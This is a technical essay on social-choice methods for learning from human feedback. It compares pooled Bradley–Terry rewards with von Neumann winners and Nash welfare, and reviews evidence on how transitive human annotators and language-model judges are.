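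Theorem 3.7 also compares the policy only with deterministic policies, which give a single answer to each prompt. For example, three answers to one prompt might be worth (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.45, 1.45) to two raters. The third has the highest product of values, about 2.10 against 2 for the others, so the method selects it. But both raters would prefer a coin toss between the first two, which is worth 1.5 to each on average.

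### The simulation with 24 raters

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem with three equally likely prompts, nine answers and 24 raters in three groups of eight. The table gives each group's rewards at the second and third prompts, leaving out small individual differences and the constant, which is 8.5.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
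| a2 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| a3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| a4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| a5 to a8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first prompt is the same except that a1 is worth 3.5, −0.25 and −0.75. So each group has a favourite, a4 is a compromise, and everybody dislikes a9. Every comparison is between a9 and another answer. In each group, half the raters make n comparisons each and the other half make 2n. Values of n range from 150 to 3,000, with 100 repetitions at each value.

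The comparison included three alternatives to the joint method. One fitted each rater's 24 weights separately, without the common space. The other two fitted a single pooled reward, either counting every comparison equally or giving every rater equal total weight. The joint method came closest to the best Nash welfare at every sample size. Separate fitting improved with more data but remained worse, with an estimation error of 0.225 at n = 3,000 against 0.119 for the joint method. Both pooled rewards remained well below the best Nash welfare regardless of the amount of data. Since one of them weighted raters equally, unequal numbers of labels can't fully explain this gap.

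The rewards in the table suggest that pooling loses information about the strength of preferences. From the Bradley–Terry formula, a4 should beat a9 in 84% of pooled comparisons, while a2 should beat a9 in only 74%. Yet a4 and a2 each have a total reward of 2 across the three groups. The strength of group 2's preference for a2 has little effect on the pooled rate, because its members can't choose a2 more than 100% of the time.

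The best policy for Nash welfare turns out to give a1 at the first prompt and a2 and a3 at the other two. On average this is worth 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58 to the three groups. Always giving a4 is worth 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so taking turns is at least as good for everybody and better for two groups. But no answer dominates a4 at any single prompt. Always giving a4 is therefore ex-post efficient at every prompt and still not Pareto efficient as a policy. (It does pass the approximate test at τ = 0.01, because once the constant of 8.5 is included, nobody's gain from switching reaches 1%.)

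### Fitting rewards to an intransitive rater

Theorem 3.7 has no separate transitivity condition because the model assumes that raters choose by reward functions, which makes their preferences transitive. If a real rater's preferences are intransitive, the true rewards in the theorem do not exist. The developer fits some reward function anyway, and the result can be worse than averaging margins.

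In an invented example, two raters compare five answers: a, b, z1, z2 and z3. Rater 1 always prefers a to b, b to each z, and each z to a. Rater 2 always prefers a to b, and prefers both a and b to each z. Neither rater has a preference among the z answers. Both raters prefer a to b, so a dominates b.

If each rater compares every pair equally often, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by their total wins, as Halpern and colleagues show. The table counts one comparison per pair and treats a tie as half a win.

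| Answer | Wins with rater 1 | Wins with rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Each z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The dominated answer b gets the highest fitted reward, about 1.35, compared with about 0.87 for a and 0 for each z. The model therefore predicts that 62% of the time raters will choose b over a, although they never do in the data. A policy that maximises this reward always produces b.

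A von Neumann winner never produces b. On average, a beats b by 1 and ties with each z, while b beats each z by 1, so any lottery that gives b positive probability loses to a. The von Neumann winners are the lotteries that exclude b and give a at least half the probability.

This is only a partial success, because b dominates the z answers and some of these winners still produce them. This happens because a ties with the z answers. If rater 1 chose each z over a 95% of the time instead of always, a would beat every other answer on average and be the only winner. The pooled reward would still rank b first, by 6 wins to 5.15.

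The pooled reward fails here because there are three z answers. With one z, a would have three wins and b two, and with two z's they would tie. Rater 1 prefers b to the z's and the z's to a, so each extra z adds a win for b and a loss for a, although it contributes nothing new to the choice. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this imbalance is easy to create by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. Giving the three z's the combined weight of one answer would return a to first place. Exact copies don't affect the von Neumann winner, though near-copies still can.

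Keeping the raters' rewards separate doesn't help. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to rater 1 alone, with the z's at 0, gives rewards of about −0.91 for a and about 0.91 for b, although rater 1 prefers a to b. Rater 2's rewards for a and b are both above 0, so a welfare function that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater selects b.

The pooled reward can also do better than the von Neumann winner. In the previous section's example with one circular rater among three, the von Neumann winner produced the dominated answer b 20% of the time. The pooled reward selects a, which is efficient, because total wins are 4 for a, 3 for c and 2 for b. Neither approach guarantees an efficient answer when some raters are intransitive.

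If every rater is strongly transitive, both approaches exclude dominated answers, at least when the reward model is unrestricted and raters compare every pair equally often. When a dominates b, each rater's margin for a against any third answer is at least as large as b's margin against that answer, so a wins more comparisons in total. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't justify averaging margins when raters are transitive.

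### What averaged margins leave out

A margin can't go above 1, however much the rater cares. In the compromise example of Zhong and colleagues, where two halves of a population have rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 in opposite orders, every average margin is 0, exactly as it would be if nobody cared which answer they got. Separate rewards keep the two situations apart, but the choice of welfare function still matters. Total reward is the same for all three answers, so a utilitarian rule, which maximises the total, can't single out the compromise B either. Nash welfare can, because B's product is 1/4 and the others' products are 0. (Adding a constant to every reward leaves B ahead by the same 1/4.)

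For one or two Bradley–Terry raters, the von Neumann winner does agree with the utilitarian choice. With one rater this is obvious. With two, let the reward of x minus the reward of y be s for the first rater and t for the second, and let F be the logistic function. On average the raters prefer x to y if

F(s) + F(t) > 1, which means F(s) > 1 − F(t) = F(−t), which means s + t > 0

So the average margin between any two answers is always in favour of the one with the higher total reward. The argument works only when there are two terms to balance, so it fails with three raters.

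| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of x minus reward of y | 4 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing x | 98.2% | 26.9% | 18.2% | 47.8% |
| Margin | 0.96 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.04 |

The total reward is 1.5 higher for x, but the average margin is slightly in favour of y, so the von Neumann winner always produces y. Making rater 1's preference stronger wouldn't change this. Even an infinite reward difference would only raise rater 1's margin to 1, and the other two raters' margins add up to about −1.10.

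Whether this is a defect depends on what the rewards measure. A Bradley–Terry reward difference is the log odds of choosing one answer over the other, so it is large for a rater who chooses consistently. A rater may be consistent because they care a lot or because the comparison is easy. Adding these rewards gives the most consistent raters the most influence. Averaging margins caps every rater's influence on a pair at the same level, which some developers may well prefer.

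Without rater labels, a developer can't recover the missing information from the averages. If everybody had a reward difference of −0.09, the average chance of choosing x would again be 47.8%, but y would have the higher total reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the function from reward differences to probabilities is nonlinear. They also report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of types in the population, so a developer could then maximise any welfare function.

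### When reward learning fails transitive raters

The results so far assume that each answer's reward can be set independently. Real reward models calculate rewards from shared parameters so that they can score answers nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that sharing parameters can violate efficiency even when every rater has a strict ranking.

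"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, and tests two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater ranks one answer above another, the learned reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward gives the same ranking. Theorem 3.1 shows that for every loss function in a broad convex family, including the one for Bradley–Terry models, there are cases where the fitted reward violates both requirements.

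The following numbers fit their construction. Answers a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. The copies a′ and b′ match a and b except that their first feature is lower by a tiny amount e, while c′ has features (−e, e/2). Three quarters of the raters give the features weights of 1 and 4, so they rank the answers, from best to worst, a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The rest use weights of −1 and 0 and rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, so all raters put c′ above c.

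A Bradley–Terry model has to fit all these comparisons with a single pair of weights. When e is very small, only the comparisons between the a, b and c families affect the fit much, and the best weights are close to 0.76 and 0. The fitted reward then depends almost entirely on the first feature, where c′ is slightly below c. The model therefore ranks c above c′, although every rater prefers c′. It also violates majority consistency, because the weights 1 and 4 would reproduce the majority's ranking exactly.

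The mistake would not affect a policy that simply maximised the fitted reward, since a still has the highest reward and the policy would produce neither c nor c′. It matters when the policy also gives some probability to lower-ranked answers, as it does under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or when the developer uses the same reward model to choose between new answers that resemble c and c′. So transitive raters are not enough for efficiency when the reward model has limited flexibility.

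Ge and colleagues also show that training on the majority's choice for each pair can achieve majority consistency, but that any rule that returns a linear ranking and uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They therefore designed a rule that satisfies both requirements by imposing Pareto optimality as a constraint. This impossibility result doesn't apply to the von Neumann winner, which uses the size of each margin and returns a lottery.

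A general preference model can still have this problem. The theorem for averaged margins assumes a table with a separate entry for every rater and pair. A neural network that predicts preferences also shares parameters between pairs, so its predicted margins can violate the inequalities the proof relies on, even if the raters' true margins satisfy them.

### Worst-case losses and measured accuracy

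One way to compare the two approaches is by how much average utility each can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's policy. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Each user chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula in which β multiplies the difference in utility, so a higher β means more consistent choices.

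Some loss is unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison. In an example with β = 5 and 1,000 users, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0 to 198 of them, while x is worth 0 and y is worth 0.1 to the other 802. Almost all of the first group choose x and about 62% of the second choose y, so y wins just over 50% of the comparisons. But average utility is 0.198 for x and 0.080 for y, so choosing y loses about 60% of the average utility that x would give. With only two answers, maximizing a pooled reward and taking the von Neumann winner both give y. Gölz and colleagues prove that at β = 5 no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.53 from one comparison per user.

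The two methods separate when there are more answers. The table gives their distortion bounds for large amounts of data.

| | No limit on leaving the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (RLHF) | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially in β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

When each user supplies one comparison, β/2 is the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. If training limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, and the developer selects the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can have no bound in terms of β. These are worst cases over all populations, so they don't predict the typical difference between two trained models.

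The bounds favour averaged preferences, but they do not cover intransitive raters. Every user in this analysis has a utility for each answer and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so every user satisfies the condition of the efficiency theorem. Nash learning has an advantage here because of how it handles disagreement between raters whose individual preferences are transitive.

Researchers have mostly evaluated trained models on prediction. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that its general preference model outperformed a Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. This is evidence that the extra flexibility can improve prediction, but not that it affects efficiency, because the benchmark has a single correct label for each pair, while dominance depends on what each rater prefers.

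### Sharing probability in proportion to support

A pooled reward and the von Neumann winner can choose different answers even when both are efficient. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, two people rank red first and three rank blue first, so the von Neumann winner always selects blue. But red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a pooled reward selects red. Under either rule, some people never get their favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe the pooled rule as favouring broad acceptability, which fits this example because red is nobody's last choice.

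Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that if 50.1% of raters prefer one of two answers, both methods produce it every time, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the policy. They want each answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first.

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and returns that rater's favourite answer. A developer can't implement it from pooled comparisons, because these don't always determine how many raters rank each answer first. Suppose half the raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair is tied. If half instead rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, every pair is still tied, but b now has half the first places and a has none.

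Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the data. One limit is that an answer's share can't exceed its lowest win rate, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to each of the others. In the colour example, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0 for green. They add up to 100%, so they must be the actual shares, and a fully proportional policy would produce blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

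Their method also satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity, which requires that an answer's probability not fall when raters move it up in their rankings. The von Neumann winner violates monotonicity. When each margin in a three-answer cycle is 0.2, every answer gets a probability of 1/3, but in the earlier example a got only 1/5, even though its lead over b was larger, at 0.6.

Kim and colleagues assume that every rater has a strict ranking. A rater with circular preferences may have no first choice, so it isn't clear what proportional representation would mean for that person. The limit from the lowest win rate still makes sense and can be useful. In the example with one circular rater among three, the limits are 1/3 for a, 0 for b and 1/3 for c. A policy with probabilities proportional to these limits would produce a and c with probability 1/2 each and never produce b, unlike the von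 Neumann winner.

But such a policy would handle noisy raters badly. Suppose there are two answers, a and b, and every rater chooses a over b 60% of the time. The limits are then 60% and 40%, so the policy would produce b 40% of the time, even though a dominates b and every rater is transitive. The von Neumann winner would always produce a.

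## How transitive human and model raters are

The guarantee requires strongly transitive raters, but most experiments test only for circular preferences. Circular preferences violate strong transitivity, but a rater can also violate it without having any.

### What a cycle in the data can mean

Suppose a dataset has one label per pair of answers and doesn't record who gave it. For one prompt, the labels rank a above b, b above c and c above a. They could have come from one rater with circular preferences, from three consistent raters with the rankings abc, bca and cab who each labelled one pair, or from one rater who ranks the answers abc and slipped on the last pair. The developer can't tell which from the labels alone. Recording who gave each label would let the developer distinguish disagreement between raters from a cycle within one rater, but the developer would still have to ask the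 same rater again to find out whether a cycle was a slip.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, lists common sources of cycles: near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several good answers, and groups of annotators who disagree. Each of these can produce cycles even if no individual has circular preferences.

Noise alone produces many cycles. Take a rater who ranks the answers a, b, c but picks the wrong one in each comparison with probability e. A cycle appears if the rater slips only on a against c, or slips on both of the other pairs and not on that one:

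(1 − e)² · e + e² · (1 − e) = e · (1 − e)

If a rater has transitive preferences but misjudges each pair independently with probability e, a fraction e(1 − e) of triples will be cycles. That is 9% at an error rate of 10%, and 25% if the rater flips a coin. The same rater reverses an earlier choice with probability 2e(1 − e), so noise produces cycles at half the rate of reversals. If a rater's cycle rate is much higher than half their reversal rate, noise is probably not the whole explanation.

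### One person weighing several attributes

In an experiment that Kenneth May published in 1954, 62 college students compared three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and nobody showed the opposite cycle. Each student judged each pair only once, so some of the 17 may have made a mistake, but mistakes would probably have produced a few opposite cycles too.

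The direction makes sense if the students counted attributes. Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) discusses how one person can reproduce the voting paradox this way. Each attribute acts as a voter with a consistent ranking, and the person prefers the option that wins on most attributes.

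The pooled votes in May's experiment were 39 to 23 for x over y, 57 to 5 for y over z and 33 to 29 for z over x. As fractions of the 62 votes on each pair, the margins add up to 72/62, or about 1.16. For strongly transitive raters, this sum can't exceed 1 on average. The excess here is only about one standard error, so the pooled votes alone would be weak evidence against strong transitivity.

Preferences between gambles can cycle for a similar reason. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely amounts: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three pay 5 on average, but the first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations, as does the second compared with the third, and the third compared with the first. A person who picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler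 and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and reported cycles even after considering explanations that combine transitive preferences with noise.

Answers from a language model also have several attributes, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, so annotators' preferences could cycle in the same way. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs such cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on four dimensions, by changing which dimension decides each pair. These cycles can be used to test whether a preference model can learn cyclic preferences, but they are not evidence that annotators have them.

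### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cycles in one person's preferences comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. The chances in neighbouring gambles were so close that people might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles was large enough to notice, so someone who always chose the larger prize between neighbours might choose the better chance here, completing a cycle.

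Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitivity. Each judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to interfere with memory. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. He concluded that some people violated it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), dispute both the statistics and the interpretation. They point out that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with the correct statistical distribution and found only one significant violation. They also argue that a person can violate weak transitivity without ever having a circular preference. In their example, an academic ranks three places to meet a student by how near they are to that day's classroom. She teaches in three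 buildings, so her ranking varies between days but is consistent within each day. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

They therefore tested whether each person's choices could come from a mixture of strict rankings. For up to five alternatives, this is possible exactly when, for every three of them,

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

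This inequality requires the three margins around a cycle to add up to at most 1, a limit that strongly transitive raters also obey. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies that violated the inequality somewhere, but only one did so significantly.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles, one modelled on Tversky's. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, in two of the three sets. The researchers estimated that their test would detect a violation 76.6% of the time on average. They based this on 1,000 sets of choice probabilities drawn at random from all those that violate the model, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the test would detect mild violations.

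### The reply to the reanalysis

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak but objects to the test. Suppose a person chooses between the options in all three pairs in each of 100 sessions. In 66 sessions the choices form a cycle, and in the other 34 they form the opposite cycle. Every session is intransitive, yet the overall choice frequencies are almost the same as the academic's and pass the test. Birnbaum therefore recommends looking at the pattern of choices within each session.

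He also questions the assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent. For 15 of the 18 students, choices were more similar between sessions close together in time than between sessions far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. His alternative model assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a session but makes random errors. He estimates the error rate from reversals. In an earlier study with 327 participants, he and Roman Gutierrez estimated that 1% were truly intransitive on a triple of gambles like Tversky's.

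One student in the replication still looks intransitive. With four of the gambles numbered 1 to 4, this student chose 2 over 1 in 80% of cases, 3 over 2 in 85%, 4 over 3 in 90%, but 1 over 4 in 80%. Birnbaum notes that this cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 sessions, but that it may be due to chance because there are five ways to pick four gambles. Ranyard and Taylor are less sceptical. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, they reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak transitivity in ways that their model of attribute-by-attribute comparison predicted.

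### Why a mixture of rankings is not enough

The strong condition for the efficiency guarantee concerns how often a rater chooses each answer, whether those choices come from a circular preference or from rankings that change from day to day. The academic with three classrooms therefore fails it. Even if changing rankings show that such choices are rational, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

It does support a weaker guarantee. We can treat each of a person's rankings as a separate rater, weighted by the share of the time the person holds it. The average margins stay the same, and the theorem's proof applies because each of these raters has a strict ranking. So if every person always prefers a to b, the von Neumann winner never produces b. If each person chooses a over b with probability at least 1 − e, the limit for intransitive raters shows that a von Neumann winner that ever produces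 b gives a and b a combined probability of at most 2e, which is 20% when e is 10%.

Birnbaum's objection doesn't affect this result, because the von Neumann winner depends only on choice frequencies. If a mixture of rankings could have produced those frequencies, the weaker guarantee holds even if the person's actual choices were circular in every session.

A similar guarantee holds for people who count attributes, like May's students. If a beats b on every attribute, then a wins at least as many attributes against any third answer as b does, so the inequality in the proof holds for that pair even though the rater's preferences can be circular.

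### How consistent annotators are

The gamblers' choices are weak evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The recent evidence on annotators is about whether they repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% where they had called it slightly better.

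If all pairs were equally hard, a reversal rate of 32% would correspond to an error rate of 20%, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. At that error rate, the formula above gives cycles in 16% of triples even when the underlying preferences are perfectly transitive. A similar cycle rate among annotators would therefore not be evidence of circular preferences.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether annotators' answers always express a preference. They looked for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same content twice on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%), although some of those prompts differed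 in meaning. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of the PRISM cases in which the content was identical, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them (57%). They had already selected these cases for inconsistency, so the percentage is not an estimate for annotation in general. The study also does not measure cycles, because it compares scores for one item rather than choices among three.

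Unstable scores can violate strong transitivity if some answers are harder to score than others. Suppose a rater always gives y a score of 58 and z a score of 50, while the score for x varies normally around an average of 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If the rater chooses the answer with the higher score at the time, y always beats z, x beats y 53% of the time, and x beats z 63% of the time. These preferences have no cycle and satisfy moderate transitivity, but strong transitivity would require x to beat z every time.

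### How many repeats a test needs

To test whether a rater's preferences are transitive, a developer can choose three answers and ask about each pair many times, mixing in other questions and changing which answer comes first. The rater violates weak transitivity only if the majority choices for the three pairs form a cycle. To test strong transitivity, the developer checks whether the rater prefers x to y but chooses x over z less often than y over z. This requires estimating the difference between two frequencies, which takes more data when the difference is small.

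The table gives rough numbers for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the violation. They assume that answers are independent and that the developer named the suspected violation in advance. The rows for the strong condition also assume that the rater clearly prefers x to y.

| Condition | Rater's true choices | Repeats per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A cycle with 80% at each step | about 25 |
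| Weak | A cycle with 67% at each step | about 85 |
| Weak | A cycle with 60% at each step | about 240 |
| Strong | x beats z 10% of the time, y beats z 40% | about 30 |
| Strong | x beats z 70% of the time, y beats z 80% | about 230 |
| Strong | x beats z 75% of the time, y beats z 80% | about 860 |

Tversky's experiment and the replication used 20 repeats per pair, which is enough to find only large violations because the 95% margin of error for the difference between two frequencies can be as much as 31 percentage points. With 230 repeats per pair, comparing five answers to one prompt would take 2,300 judgements from a single person, whose preferences might drift in the meantime. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Those datasets therefore can't show whether individual annotators meet the strong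 condition.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as raters, and a model can answer the same question thousands of times. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models to compare three other models' answers to a range of instructions. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates for three judges of long answers, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports one for a small Llama model.

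| Judge | Non-transitive cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |

GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. The other rates are harder to compare because the studies count differently. *LFQA-HP-1M*, for example, leaves out triples in which one answer wins the first two comparisons, which raises the rate for a coin-flipping judge above 25%.

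Cycles also cluster on certain inputs. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. On the worst document, one judge produced cycles in 30.4% of triples, more than coin flips would on average. A judge with a low overall cycle rate can therefore still give no usable ranking for some prompts.

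The order in which a judge sees the answers causes some of the cycles. A judge that always picked the first answer would prefer a to b, b to c and c to a if the developer presented the pairs in that order. Xu and colleagues found that order affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on over 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. But it still produced some cycles on instructions where order didn't affect its preferences. Asking it to reason step by step made order matter less but produced more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning, even though accuracy improved.

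Newer models still have these problems, at least when they answer without reasoning first. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They read the choice probabilities from the model's output, so they didn't need to repeat questions. Each model judged six sets of violations in two presentation orders, making 60 cases. The choices were weakly transitive in 36 cases. In the other 24 they failed weak transitivity, and therefore the strong condition too. Only eight cases had a single ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair. In those eight, any departure from the strong condition must be small, because the margins of two answers against a third can be out of order by at most 0.2.

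Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared transitive. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable way to define a judge's margin, but averaging different sets is not, because the efficiency theorem applies to each prompt separately.

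*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on strong transitivity. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: city populations, isotope half-lives, the humour of jokes, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. The models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings, several times each. For every triple, the researchers calculated how far the choice frequencies fell short of strong transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with what sampling noise would produce if each model had a single score for every item.

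The shortfall was significantly larger than noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and significant intransitivity remained even with wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. With this many comparisons, even a small shortfall can be significant, so the result is evidence that the violations are real but does not establish that they would do much damage to a policy.

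Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking, and they suggest that the choices come from such a mixture. If so, the weaker guarantee for changing rankings would apply to these judges. But Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture could reproduce the choice probabilities in only 13 of their 60 cases. Both findings can hold, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting exactly. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human choices in the runaway-car task, but those data pool many people's answers, so they can't show whether any one person is strongly transitive.

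## Whether unanimity should bind when a rater's preferences are cyclic

When a rater's preferences are cyclic, the von Neumann winner can produce answer b even though every rater prefers answer a. Whether this is a fault in the policy depends on how much weight a preference between two answers deserves when it is part of a cycle. Zhong and colleagues leave that question to others, assuming that somebody has already decided which preferences are admissible and how much each party counts.

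### An efficiency result without transitivity

The von Neumann winner satisfies one kind of unanimity even when raters' preferences are intransitive. Suppose each rater m prefers lottery q to lottery p whenever qᵀN_m p is positive. Then no other lottery is at least as good as the winner for every rater and better for at least one.

The proof adds up the raters' margins. Let p be the winner, and suppose that such a lottery q exists.

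1. For every rater m, qᵀN_m p ≥ 0, and for at least one rater it is positive.
2. Averaging over the raters gives qᵀNp > 0, so q beats p on average.
3. No lottery beats the von Neumann winner, so q cannot exist.

The proof doesn't involve comparing one of a rater's margins with another, so it holds whether or not those margins are consistent with each other. It also holds if the raters have unequal weights, as long as every weight is positive and p wins under those weights.

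The result carries over to a policy learned from limited data. If no lottery beats the policy by more than ε, and a change of policy makes none of the M raters worse off, then no rater gains more than Mε from the change. With three raters and ε = 0.01, the most any rater could gain is 0.03. This limit shrinks in proportion to ε, whereas the theorem's limit on the probability of b shrinks only in proportion to √ε.

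### The cyclic rater's view of the swap

In the earlier three-rater case, rater 1 ranks the answers a, b, c, rater 3 ranks them c, a, b, and rater 2 prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The winner produces a and b 20% of the time each and c 60% of the time. Moving b's 20% to a gives the lottery (2/5, 0, 3/5). Rater 2 opposes this change, even though all three raters prefer a to b.

The table compares a draw from the new lottery with an independent draw from the old one.

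| | Prefers the new draw | Prefers the old draw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 32% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Rater 2 | 20% | 36% | −0.16 |
| Rater 3 | 32% | 24% | 0.08 |
| All three at once | 8% | 0% | 0.08 |

Rater 2 objects because a does worse than b against c, the most common draw. The swap changes the result only when the new lottery produces a in place of b, which happens 20% of the time. If the old lottery then produces a or b, rater 2 gains 1. If it produces c, rater 2 loses 2, because rater 2 prefers b to c and c to a. The expected change for rater 2 is 0.2 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2) = −0.16.

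Unanimity about answers therefore doesn't imply unanimity about policies. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* distinguishes the two by where it places the words "all voters". Ex-post efficiency concerns the probability that all voters prefer one draw to another (the last row of the table). Efficiency over lotteries concerns whether each voter, taken separately, is more likely to prefer the new draw (the first three rows). When every voter has a ranking, efficiency over lotteries implies ex-post efficiency. Here Rater 2 has no ranking, and the von Neumann winner is efficient over lotteries but not ex post.

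### Does producing b wrong everyone?

One position holds that it does:

1. Every rater prefers a to b.
2. The policy could have produced a whenever it produced b.
3. If everyone prefers an available answer to the one produced, the policy made the wrong choice, whatever other answers exist.
4. The policy should therefore never produce b.

The third premise is plausible because users receive answers, not lotteries. When a user receives b, all three raters would rather the user saw a. Rater 2's objection to the swap depends on how a and b compare with a second, independent draw, and users never see that comparison.

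But the premise is too strong as it stands. If every rater shares rater 2's cycle, the premise rules out every answer, so it can't guide the choice. Its defenders could restrict it to cases where at least one answer is undominated. But in the earlier group of ten, a single rater who ranked the answers a, b, c left only a undominated. The restricted premise would then require the policy to produce a every time, although the other nine raters prefer c to a.

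The opposing position holds that a preference has this authority only within a coherent ordering:

1. A rater's preference for a over b counts against b because it indicates that a is better by the rater's own standards.
2. "Better" cannot run in a circle.
3. At least one of rater 2's three preferences is therefore a poor guide to what is better, and the choices alone don't reveal which one.
4. So rater 2's preference for a over b doesn't establish that a is better by rater 2's standards, and producing b may not wrong everyone.

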